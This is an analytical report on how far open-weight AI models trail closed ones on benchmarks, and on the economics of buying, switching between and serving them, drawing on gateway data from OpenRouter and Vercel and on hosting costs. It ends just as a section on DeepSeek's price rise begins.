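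The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models in April. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, some of which were not public, it was about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 96% on a public mathematics contest, where GPT-5.5 scored 99%, but 44% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make V4 Pro look bad.

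Tuning is probably not the whole explanation, because CAISI's private tests were also harder. A test on which two models score 96% and 99% is too easy to reveal how far apart they are.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar result when it rebuilt its main index in October. For the first time, most of the index (60%) relied on private questions or hidden answers. K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one (46 to 58).

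The new version also changed the index's subject matter. It added Terminal-Bench Science, which makes up 15% of the index. If Artificial Analysis' scores on that benchmark are close to Amazon's, it accounts for about 4 of the 12 points. Open-weight models also don't lose to every closed model on private tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on a private coding benchmark, compared with 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

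Amazon's figures show the largest reversal. K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by nearly 7 points on DeepSWE but trailed it by 27 points (58.6 to 85.3) on tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training. Amazon was promoting Ergo, which scored highest among the open-weight models, so its choice of tasks deserves some suspicion. But even on these tasks, K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. Closed models had improved so quickly by September that a lag of a few months meant a very large difference in score.

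### Catching up in three eras

*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), argues that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history. It divides that history into three eras and tests the models of each era on the tasks that mattered at the time. It then measures how long open-weight models took to match each era's first leading closed model.

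| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

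The first figure follows from their finding that the time halved with each era. They think the gap moves in cycles. A closed lab develops a new method and jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did and copy it.

The halving is based on three eras, and the last step is less than a halving if GPT-5.2 is the closed model used for comparison. An open model that matches an era's first closed model may also still trail the current leader. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

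The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On Raschka's scale, the original DeepSeek R1 was only 130 days behind in January 2025, because it matched o1-preview from the previous September. On SemiAnalysis' tests it was still 12 points short, and DeepSeek didn't close the gap until May. Cloutier and colleagues admit they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although K3 scores higher on their own benchmarks.

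### Whether the lag will grow

The gap between open and closed models has shown no clear trend since 2024. On the Progress Index, Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models by 71 days at release, DeepSeek R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and K3.1 Pro by 64. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, compared with four months for early 2026. The average gap in ECI points rose only slightly, from about 7 to 8.

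The gap in any single month can be misleading. During two months without a new Chinese flagship model, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models, and people asked whether Chinese developers were finished (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). The gap on Artificial Analysis' old index had reached 12 points before Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it to 3.

Rising training costs are one reason to expect a longer lag. According to scaling01, several US labs are working on models with about 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3 has. Few open-weight developers could afford to train models that large.

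So far, open-weight developers have used much less computing power than closed ones. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as many. K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error. K2.5 also scored 22 points higher than the original GPT-4, with just over a quarter of the training computation.

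Better methods explain part of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 2.3 in the six months between GPT-5 and K2.5, well short of eleven. The rest could come from unusually efficient design, distillation, tuning to benchmarks or errors in the estimates.

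If closed developers' advantage in computing power stays constant, so does the lag, because followers wait a fixed time for methods to improve enough to make up for it. At the same rate of improvement, doubling that advantage would add roughly 4.6 months to the lag for followers that relied on better methods alone. The advantage could grow this much if, for instance, chip limits held back closed developers' Chinese competitors.

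Closed labs also have stronger models than those the public can use, so the true lag is longer than the measured one. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, and selected outside organisations got it on 7 April. The public had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable. Counting from April instead of June would raise Ergo's lag at release from 175 to 238 days.

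This hidden lead is not new. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for Mythos and Fable. Judging by those two cases, the hidden lead has shrunk. It could grow again if labs hold back more models because they consider them dangerous.

AI might widen the gap by speeding up research at the labs that have the best models. Closed labs would benefit first and could use each improvement to make the next one sooner. The leading closed developers have been releasing models more often, every 51 days on average in the agentic era compared with every 120 in the reasoning era. But that doesn't prove AI is speeding up their research, and open-weight developers have capable AI too. According to scaling01, K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level chip code that makes AI experiments run faster.

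Recent trends give conflicting projections of whether the lag will grow or shrink. In scaling01's July analysis, Anthropic's ECI scores were rising by 18 points a year even without Mythos, and Moonshot's by 14. If that continued, Moonshot's lag behind Anthropic would grow by about three months every year. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If that continued, the lag would disappear in about eleven months.

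One of these forecasts has already been partly tested. Based on the overall trend in Chinese models' scores, scaling01 projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, with a 90% range starting in late December 2026. K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5, which is at about the same level as Mythos Preview, on 4 November, four months ahead of the projection. However, it did so on the Progress Index, where Kimi models have done better than on the ECI.

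## Why buyers choose open models and how quickly they switch

A lag of a few months rules out open-weight models for some work but doesn't matter for other work. A company that sorts customer emails gains nothing from a more capable model once it has one that sorts them correctly. A company whose agent is rewriting its payment system may be willing to pay several times as much for slightly fewer mistakes.

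### When a model is good enough

Uber compared models for reviewing programmers' code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the most expensive open-weight model cost $0.30 per review, while closed ones cost between $0.50 and $2.50. Suppose the $2.50 model catches one more serious bug in every hundred reviews. Those hundred reviews cost $220 more, so the expensive model is worth buying only if a missed bug costs Uber more than $220. In general, a buyer should pay for the better model if

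(*e*₁ − *e*₂) × *L* > *c*₂ − *c*₁,

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates of the cheaper and the better model, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their costs per task, and *L* is the cost of an error. When errors are cheap or both models rarely make them, the cheaper model wins.

Most gateway traffic seems to be work of this kind. In *Model Release Exhaustion*, Tunguz (2026) calculated that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. The six models that handle most of those tokens deliver about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the cost of Claude Fable 5. Token counts exaggerate the amount of work involved, but a fortyfold price difference is likely to matter to buyers.

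Buyers don't always do this arithmetic. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending nearly in half, partly by making open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 the default for routine tasks, CXM (2026) reported. Engineers could still choose any model. Reusing more cached text saved about as much as changing models did. The episode suggests that some spending on expensive models comes from habit.

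### Lambert's argument for two markets

Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects (2026), that these two kinds of demand will support two lasting markets. He expects a few closed developers to sell the best models at high margins, and many more companies to share the business of running and adapting open ones.

Lambert starts from coding agents, which he considers the first large market where customers keep paying a substantial premium for better models. He thinks people who depend on an agent for their work will always want the best one, and he would pay $2,000 a month for today's tools. One objection is that each task gets easier for every model, and the premium disappears once open-weight models make few enough mistakes at it. Closed developers therefore need a continuing supply of harder work that customers value. Lambert expects them to find it, because smarter models open new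 markets. If extra intelligence stopped being useful, he thinks closed developers would compete on speed or efficiency instead.

Lambert also expects the best closed developers to always offer the most intelligence for a given cost. They can design the model, its tools and the computers that serve it to work together, whereas an open-weight model has to run on many companies' systems. This is an advantage, but developers of open-weight models can sell integrated products too. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that demand is very high for Moonshot's and Zhipu's coding subscriptions, even though anyone can download the models behind them.

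He says many businesses want to switch to open models but find that today's fail at tasks unlike those they were trained on. He expects developers eventually to stop trying to match Claude and GPT and to make cheap, specialised models instead. For a repetitive job, a small model could be ten times as fast and cost a hundredth as much, and a closed agent could call it as a tool. So far, though, the money has gone to large models built for long agent jobs, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, and a developer that specialised in small models would lose those sales.

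Lambert's last premise is that businesses keep an open-weight model once it does the job, because setting it up was expensive. In this account, they build their own tools on these models because several companies compete at every step of serving them, which keeps prices low and predictable. If the premise is true, even an old model can bring in steady business for years. Lambert gives no data for it, and the gateway data below suggest much faster turnover.

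Lambert concludes that the open-model economy will be worth far more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which he expects to be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years. Even if he is right, the developers of open-weight models could capture little of that value. If competition pushes prices down to cost, most of the benefit goes to customers, and Lambert accepts that developers may lack the revenue to keep making larger models. He also thinks a shortage of computing power and investor subsidies are distorting prices in 2026, so those prices can't settle the question.

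### Which work attracts the money

Vercel sorts its gateway's traffic by type of work, which allows a rough test of whether buyers split their spending this way. The table's last column shows each type's share of spending divided by its share of tokens, so 1.0 is the average price per token.

| Type of work, April 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | 40.0% | 19.6% | 0.5 |
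| Coding agents | 20.4% | 21.8% | 1.1 |
| App generation | 7.0% | 11.2% | 1.6 |
| Back-office agents | 5.8% | 15.0% | 2.6 |

The last two rows swap the percentages Vercel printed, which appear to be in the wrong columns. As printed, the full columns add up to 120% and 80%. Swapping the figures for app generation, back-office agents and "other" brings both totals to about 100%. The printed figures would also make back-office work unusually cheap, but the accompanying text says companies pay extra for it because errors can have legal or financial consequences. The corrected back-office price also fits later months, such as June, when Vercel found that back-office agents used 5% of tokens and accounted for 14% of spending.

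Closed models dominate the types of work where Vercel considers mistakes most costly, which are coding, back-office work and app generation. In June, Anthropic took at least 72% of spending on each. In April, it took 87% of back-office spending but only 26% of spending on consumer applications. Open-weight models such as Kimi, MiniMax and GLM got most of their traffic that month from consumer applications and software building.

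Lambert's argument predicts this pattern, but it is partly circular. Back-office tokens are expensive largely because companies use Claude for them, and Claude is expensive. Vercel infers from the price that customers are paying to avoid mistakes, but they could also be paying for a familiar brand or contract terms their lawyers prefer.

The two kinds of demand also exist within the same type of work and the same company. In coding, for example, DeepSeek handles much of the volume on Vercel, while Anthropic receives most of the money. Teams that send more than ten million requests a month use 35 models regularly, on average. They use cheap models for steps such as working out what a user wants and expensive ones for difficult reasoning. In July, Vercel found that a quarter of large teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, typically because they had been paying well above the average.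 Another quarter raised theirs by at least 20%, and these teams had typically been paying less than the average. A company can therefore buy in both of Lambert's markets and move work between them every month.

### Why developers choose open weights and why some leave

Besides price, buyers choose open-weight models for privacy, the freedom to fine-tune and independence from any single supplier. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export-control directive took effect and Anthropic suspended access to the model until 1 July. A government can also restrict companies that host open-weight models, but it can't recall downloaded copies. Open weights also help with ordinary failures, because customers can often move to another host without changing the model. About 3.5% of requests on Vercel succeed only after the gateway reroutes them.

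More developers use open models than closed ones, 79% against 71%, according to a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These shares add up to 100%, so the percentages apply to developers who already use some model. Open-model users also had slightly more uses for their models, an average of 5.1 against 4.6 for closed-model users. Closed models were ahead only in South America and Western Europe.

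A count of developers is a poor measure of how much they use or spend, since someone who runs a small model on a laptop counts as much as a team processing billions of tokens. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, meaning use in a working product or service. Mozilla compared production rates by company size for 954 professional developers and found that larger companies had higher rates than smaller ones with closed models, but not with open ones. It concludes that the obstacle is a lack of good tools for deploying open models, rather than capability or budget.

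Answers to the survey's question about obstacles, from a weighted sample of 1,411, support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Only 17% said model performance wasn't good enough, but the most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or computing. Other complaints were security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%), and the difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling (23%).

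Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them, in a sample of 1,410. The two groups mentioned cost and compliance at similar rates, but former users cited operational problems more often. Cost therefore seems to bother users without driving many of them away. Mozilla makes and promotes open technology, so a finding that open models need better tools suits it, but comparing former and current users is more informative than just listing complaints.

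Privacy can both attract buyers to open-weight models and deter them. An open-weight model keeps data private only if the company runs it securely itself or uses a host it trusts, and proving this to an auditor takes work. Closed developers usually provide security certification, support for US health-privacy rules and an option not to retain customers' data.

### The savings that buyers passed up

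In 2025, many buyers paid more for closed models that scored lower than open ones. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much this cost them. They collected each model's daily token counts and prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them to the model's scores on four tests: the science test GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU Pro, the programming-contest problems of LiveCodeBench, and LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

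Open models processed about 20% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue during that period. They scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, at roughly a sixth of the price. Nagle and Yue first asked whether price and test scores could explain the low use of open models. They fitted an equation of the form

log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ (test scores) + β₃ (open) + error

to between 82 and 264 models, depending on which scores were available. The estimates of β₃ ran from about −1.0 to −2.1, which means that an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed model with the same price and scores. In the versions that let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models, the result was no longer statistically significant. The equation also describes a correlation and can't show that openness itself put buyers off.

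The savings estimate comes from a simulation covering fourteen weeks of the summer:

1. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a given test.
2. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's use to it. Where several qualified, they tried choosing the best performer, the cheapest, or the best value for money.
3. They added up the difference in cost and repeated the exercise for each test.

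One such pair was GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. Qwen scored 75% on GPQA to GPT-4.1's 67% and cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 got far more use. Across all the simulations, customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of their OpenRouter spending, with a median of 71%. Those savings would come to between $104 million and $146 million over a full year. The average test score would also have risen by 14%.

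To extend the result to the whole market, Nagle and Yue multiplied the median by $35.1 billion, an estimate of worldwide spending on model access in 2025 based on Menlo Ventures' survey. This gave their preferred figure of $24.8 billion in missed savings. Other estimates of the market's size gave figures as high as $48.3 billion. They estimated that open models were already providing $350 million to $1.23 billion in savings.

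The $24.8 billion estimate assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical and that the four tests measure what buyers wanted. The second assumption is weaker. A saving of 71% is possible only if at least 71% of all spending went to closed models that the method counts as inferior. In one September week, Anthropic alone received about 62% of the revenue of the ten largest developers, so the estimate implies that much of the spending on Claude was a poor choice. But many people bought Claude to work as an agent on large programming projects, and none of the four tests measures that.

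Nagle and Yue suggest that the buyers may have had good reasons for their choices, since tests may miss qualities such as reliability and safety, a large supplier can be held legally responsible, and changing models costs money. Suppose a team spends $1,000 a month on GPT-4.1 and could save $910 by moving to Qwen. If rewriting and retesting its prompts costs $5,000, the savings would take five and a half months to cover that. A better model will probably be available by then, so the team could sensibly stay with GPT-4.1.

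Other explanations involve mistakes. Some buyers hadn't noticed the newer models, and others preferred a famous supplier because nobody would blame them for choosing it. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that believed an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions to a Chinese model running on the company's own computers. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, compares this caution to the early resistance to open-source software. He advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes such software. Customers could also have made some of the savings by moving to newer, cheaper closed models.

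Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens has since almost quadrupled. Their improvement at agent work explains this better than a decline in brand loyalty and misunderstanding, since such a fast change would be surprising if those had been the main obstacles in 2025. Most of the 2026 traffic was new, which means much of the increase could have happened without existing customers switching.

### What a six-week half-life measures

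Lambert claims that companies rarely replace a working model, while Cawley reported in November that models on Vercel have a half-life of six weeks. These conflict directly only if the half-life measures how soon customers stop using a model for an existing task. It could instead measure how soon a model's share of all traffic halves, which can happen even if no customer stops using it.

The share of traffic is the more likely meaning. Cawley's headline pairs the half-life with the fact that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. If new models arrive steadily and each one's share halves every six weeks, models under two months old should process

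1 − 0.5^(8.7/6) ≈ 63%

of the traffic, which fits.

A model's falling share can exaggerate how many customers it is losing, because total traffic is growing so fast. Vercel's token volume doubled between May and July, so a model would have lost half its share even if every customer had stayed and used it as much as before. If traffic kept doubling at that rate into the autumn and a model's share halved every six weeks, the number of tokens it processed would halve about every 19 weeks.

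*The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) used the OpenRouter study behind a16z's *State of AI* (2025) to compare how well models keep their customers. Five months after a group of customers started using a model, between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of them remained. A typical mobile game keeps a few percent, and software companies keep roughly 90%, by Tunguz's generous assumption. A six-week half-life would leave 8% after five months, near the bottom of the range for models, while keeping 40% corresponds to a half-life of about 16 weeks. These figures count customers, so growth in traffic doesn't distort them, but someone who tried a model for an afternoon counts as much as a company that relied on it.

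Vercel's customers also change their mix of models quickly. Among teams that used more than ten million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix. Changing models on the gateway takes one line of code. But a team can also change its mix by using a new model for a new project and leaving the old project unchanged. Kimi K3 processed nearly two-thirds of all Kimi tokens within two weeks of its release, while use of the older Kimi models fell only slightly. By contrast, Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the traffic of Claude's Sonnet models in its first full month, although the older versions were still available.

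Lambert's claim is therefore too strong for gateway customers. It may still hold for companies that fine-tune a model for a narrow task and buy directly from a host, because they have more work to redo when they switch.

### If developers stopped publishing weights

Suppose that from 5 December 2026 nobody published new weights, while closed developers carried on as usual. All existing models would remain available. If use of them halved every six weeks, the fraction left after 26 weeks would be

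0.5^(26/6) ≈ 5%.

On OpenRouter, that would cut weekly open-weight use from 195 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion.

This calculation probably exaggerates the fall, because it assumes that everyone who leaves an open-weight model goes to a closed one. Many now move to a newer open model instead. Tunguz describes how the lead among open models on OpenRouter passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi before releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the order again. After a halt in releases, customers would have no newer open model to move to, and some would stay with the one they had. If only a fraction *f* of the use that now leaves each model went to closed ones, the share left after *t* weeks would be 0.5^(*f* × *t*/6).

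| Fraction going to closed models | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 0.2% |
| Half | 22% | 5% |
| A quarter | 47% | 22% |
| A tenth | 74% | 55% |

Vercel's July data suggest that older models last longer than a six-week half-life implies, even when newer ones are available. That month, 81% of tokens on its gateway went to models added in the previous six months. The other 19% went to older models, almost four times the 5% that the half-life would predict. Turnover may have sped up between July and November, or use of a model may fall quickly at first and then level off as the remaining customers stay with it.

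The fraction moving to closed models would depend on the mix of the two kinds of demand. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the best models in early December, would be about nine months behind by June, and customers who need the best would have little reason to keep it. It would still sort emails as well as before, but a cheap closed model could win that work on price. GPT-5-Nano, which already costs less per token than the open-weight average on Vercel, accounted for 85% of the growth in OpenAI's traffic there in July.

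Llama offers only a partial comparison because it had lost its lead well before Meta switched to a closed successor. Nagle and Yue's list of the main open models that beat popular closed ones on price and test scores in the summer of 2025 includes models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI and Zhipu, but none from Meta. Llama is also absent from Tunguz's account of the changing lead on OpenRouter. Its downloads were still second only to Qwen's in February 2026, but these totals are cumulative, so they can't provide a half-life to compare with Vercel's. Llama's users could also move to Qwen or DeepSeek without giving up open weights. If open releases stopped generally, they would have to choose between an ageing open model and a closed one.

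## What it costs to serve an open model and who earns from it

A host has a reason to keep an open-weight model on sale only while customers pay at least what it costs to run. Most of that cost is for chips, which the host pays for by the hour whether or not anyone is using them. The cost of a million tokens is the server's hourly cost divided by the millions of tokens it processes in an hour:

cost per million tokens = *H* / (0.0036 × *R* × *u*).

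Here *H* is the hourly cost in dollars, *R* is the number of tokens per second the server can process when fully loaded, and *u* is the fraction of that capacity customers use. The factor 0.0036 converts tokens per second into millions of tokens per hour.

SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* gives a measured speed of 6,083 tokens per second for each Nvidia B300 chip running the model, with every user receiving 50 tokens per second. A B300 costs a large cloud company that owns its chips $2.26 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*. At full use, a million tokens would cost

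2.26 / (0.0036 × 6,083) ≈ $0.10.

If customers used only a fifth of the capacity, the cost would be $0.52. For a host that rents the same chip at $4 an hour, the two figures are $0.18 and $0.91.

These costs are averages over all types of tokens, so they can't be compared directly with the price of output. SemiAnalysis measures speed with a test called AgentX, which uses long conversations with coding agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that more than 95% of the reusable text in these conversations comes from the cache.

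### Batching, partial activation and precision

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Once it has read them, it can use them for many customers' requests at little extra cost, so hosts process requests in batches.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites results from the industry benchmark MLPerf in which one of Nvidia's newest systems generated 804 tokens per second while handling five simultaneous requests. With 1,536 requests, the same class of system generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 61 times as many, so each token cost about a sixtieth as much. But each user received 32 tokens per second instead of 161, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that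 developers who charge more for a "fast mode" mostly provide it by processing fewer requests at once.

Most large open-weight models also use only some of their parameters for each token. CoreWeave, a cloud company that hosts Kimi K2.6, says the model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token. This cuts the arithmetic to about 3% of what using them all would take. All the parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones, and a large batch uses most of them at once.

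The savings can therefore be smaller than the parameter counts suggest. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, with Llama 2 70B, which uses all 70 billion. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a million output tokens cost $0.12 for gpt-oss and $0.28 for Llama. On the newer H100, they cost almost the same, at $0.27 for gpt-oss and $0.26 for Llama. Ornn took these figures from tests with different software and set-ups, so the comparison is rough.

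Lower numerical precision saves memory as well as time. Kimi K3 fits on one server with eight B300 chips at four bits per parameter, but at sixteen bits it would take up 5.6 terabytes and need three such servers. Nvidia said that software changes, including a four-bit format, had cut the cost of running DeepSeek V4 by up to 80% within about a month of its release (reported in IT之家's *英伟达刷新DeepSeek V4推理纪录*, 2026). doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that better software alone gave three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, on the same chips. Both companies were promoting their own products, but gains of this size would matter more to a host than most differences in chip rent.

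### What caching saves on one request

The table shows how much caching saves on OpenRouter's average agent request of 86,200 tokens, about 99% of them input. Per token, uncached input costs nearly 8 times as much as cached input, and OpenRouter found that output costs 28 times as much as cached input. The table gives costs as multiples of the cost of a thousand cached input tokens.

| Type of token | Relative price | Tokens, no caching | Cost | Tokens, 90% of input cached | Cost |
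|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 76,804 | 77 |
| Uncached input | 8 | 85,338 | 683 | 8,534 | 68 |
| Output | 28 | 862 | 24 | 862 | 24 |
| Total | | 86,200 | 707 | 86,200 | 169 |

Caching 90% of the input cuts the bill by a factor of 4.2. Raising the cached share to 95% would save another 18%. The whole request would cost about one cent at 12 cents per million tokens, the average price agents paid in early November.

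Caching has also been the largest reason for falling prices on OpenRouter, where the average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November. OpenRouter attributes 33% of that fall to caching, 28% to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 16% to input making up a growing share of tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). New models with lower launch prices contributed about 3%.

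### When running a model oneself is cheaper

A company that runs its own model pays for a server instead of tokens. It breaks even when

tokens per month (in millions) = monthly cost of the server / host's price per million tokens.

*Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the small host Umans, explains that the model's weights alone don't fit in the memory of eight B200 chips, so serving it takes at least two eight-B200 servers or one server with eight B300s. *How much do tokens really cost?* (Wickham, 2026) estimates that an eight-chip server would cost about $23,000 a month. That is roughly the cost of renting the chips at $4 an hour each, or of buying a $550,000 machine with a three-year loan and paying for space and power. At about 6,000 tokens per second per chip, the server could process 124 billion tokens a month if it were always busy.

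On 3 November, six of the 21 hosts that Wickham listed, including Moonshot itself, charged $3 per million input tokens, $15 for output and $0.30 for cached input. If 99% of tokens are input and 95% of the input is cached, the average price is

0.9405 × $0.30 + 0.0495 × $3 + 0.01 × $15 ≈ $0.58 per million.

Sail Research, the cheapest host for this mix, would charge $0.22. Wickham assumed more output, one token for every 20 of input, which raises the common price to $1.13 and halves the break-even volume. The lower proportion of output is closer to what agents on OpenRouter use.

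A smaller model needs much less money up front. At four bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b takes up roughly 60 gigabytes, so it fits on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. IntuitionLabs cites a rent of $2.69 an hour from the cloud company RunPod, or about $1,940 for 30 days. According to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026), OpenRouter listed the model on 19 November at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, up from $0.03 and $0.17 three months earlier. The table assumes three input tokens for each output token, without caching. It bases its estimate of how much of the H100's capacity this would take on Ornn's cost of $0.27 per million output tokens at full use.

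| Model and server | Host's average price per million | Tokens needed per month | Share of server's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, eight B300s | $0.58 (common price) | 40 billion | 32% |
| Kimi K3, eight B300s | $0.22 (cheapest host) | 104 billion | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b, one H100 | $0.26 (November) | 7.4 billion | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b, one H100 | $0.065 (August) | 30 billion | 104% |

Few companies keep their own servers this busy. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the research institute imec, cites average use of 15–22% for servers that run companies' internal developer tools. Even well-run servers rarely exceed 25–35%, because programmers work during the day while the company pays for the server all night too. At that level, a company could just about beat the common price for K3 but not the cheapest host's. The volume is also large, since forty billion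 tokens a month is about 4,100 agent conversations of average length, or nearly 200 every working day.

The K3 figures may also overstate the speed. Two days after Moonshot published the weights, aistack reported a test of K3 on an eight-B300 server. With 16 coding sessions running, the server produced 122 tokens per second in total. If aistack counted only output, and output was 1% of all tokens, the server was processing about 12,000 tokens per second, a quarter of the speed SemiAnalysis measured. At that rate, even running constantly, the server could not process enough tokens to be cheaper than paying even the common price. Serving software has improved since July, but a company with a few engineers may not match a specialised host's set-up.

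Smaller models can also be expensive to serve when the hardware is underused. In about a hundred test runs by the insurer GEICO, output from H100 hardware cost between $0.21 and $15.25 per million tokens, depending on the model and how busy the server was (*When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*). A cheaper model may also solve fewer tasks. The smaller model that aistack ran on a single chip solved about a third of 64 programming tasks, compared with about 63% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 86% for K3, although K3's training data may have included the tasks.

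aistack concludes that saving money is probably not a good reason to buy chips, and that keeping data in the building is a better one. A host can combine customers from different time zones, which fills both its batches and its nights. Companies with steady overnight work for agents could close some of this gap.

### Why competition leaves little to repay training

Hosts of the same open-weight model sell nearly the same product, and a gateway can move a customer between them automatically. A host that charges much more than its costs gives a competitor room to undercut it. In the short run, prices can fall below the full cost of serving the model, because a host with idle chips gains from any sale that brings in more than the extra electricity costs. Over time, the host also has to cover the cost of its chips or leave the business.

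None of these costs includes training, which the developer paid for and has to recover but a rival host did not. If the developer raises its price to cover training, customers can buy from a rival unless the licence or a shortage of chips prevents it.

Training is expensive compared with the margins on tokens. Wickham cites an estimate that training K3 might have cost several hundred million dollars. If it cost $300 million and Moonshot earned 10 cents above serving cost on every million tokens, Moonshot would have to serve 3 quadrillion tokens to recover the money, about as many as OpenRouter processed for all models in a year.

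The cheapest K3 hosts' prices fit this account well. A host that rented chips at $4 an hour and kept them 75% busy would pay about $0.24 per million tokens, slightly more than Sail Research charges for the agent mix. The six hosts at the common price charge more than twice that cost, perhaps partly because K3's licence requires large hosts to make an agreement with Moonshot. Such differences are normal. Ornn found that for several popular open-weight models in September, the most expensive of 18 to 22 hosts charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much for output as the cheapest. The economists Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) also found persistent price differences in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft.

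Some of the difference reflects quality. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) compared hosts of one DeepSeek model on a test of software tool use. DeepSeek's own service scored 81%, most other hosts scored five to seven points lower, and DigitalOcean scored 58%. On a science test, DeepSeek scored 90% and Sail Research 71%. But price is a poor guide to quality. DigitalOcean charged nearly the common price for K3, while Wafer, a much cheaper host, scored 76% on the tool-use test.

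Competition also makes prices unstable. overfeed.news recorded OpenRouter's listed prices every day from 22 August to 19 November and counted 732 changes, 97% of them for open-weight models. None of Anthropic's 22 models changed price. Price cuts only slightly outnumbered increases, and 41% of changes returned a model to an earlier price. Of the 61 models that ended the period at a different price, 38 had become more expensive.

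The rise in gpt-oss-120b's price is an example. In August, its output sold for $0.17 per million tokens, close to Ornn's lowest estimates of the cost of producing it on a fully used chip ($0.12 on an A100 and $0.15 on a B200). Few hosts can keep their chips fully used, so the price was probably too low to last.

The number of companies selling inference on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 during the year, which suggests that entering the business is easy. Wickham suspects that some of the cheapest hosts are spending investors' money to win customers, so the growth doesn't prove that the business is profitable. Customers' spending on paid tokens grew faster than the number of sellers, rising 8.4-fold between January and November, so the average seller's revenue probably rose about fivefold. When growth slows, some of the new hosts may be unable to cover their costs.

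### DeepSeek's price rise

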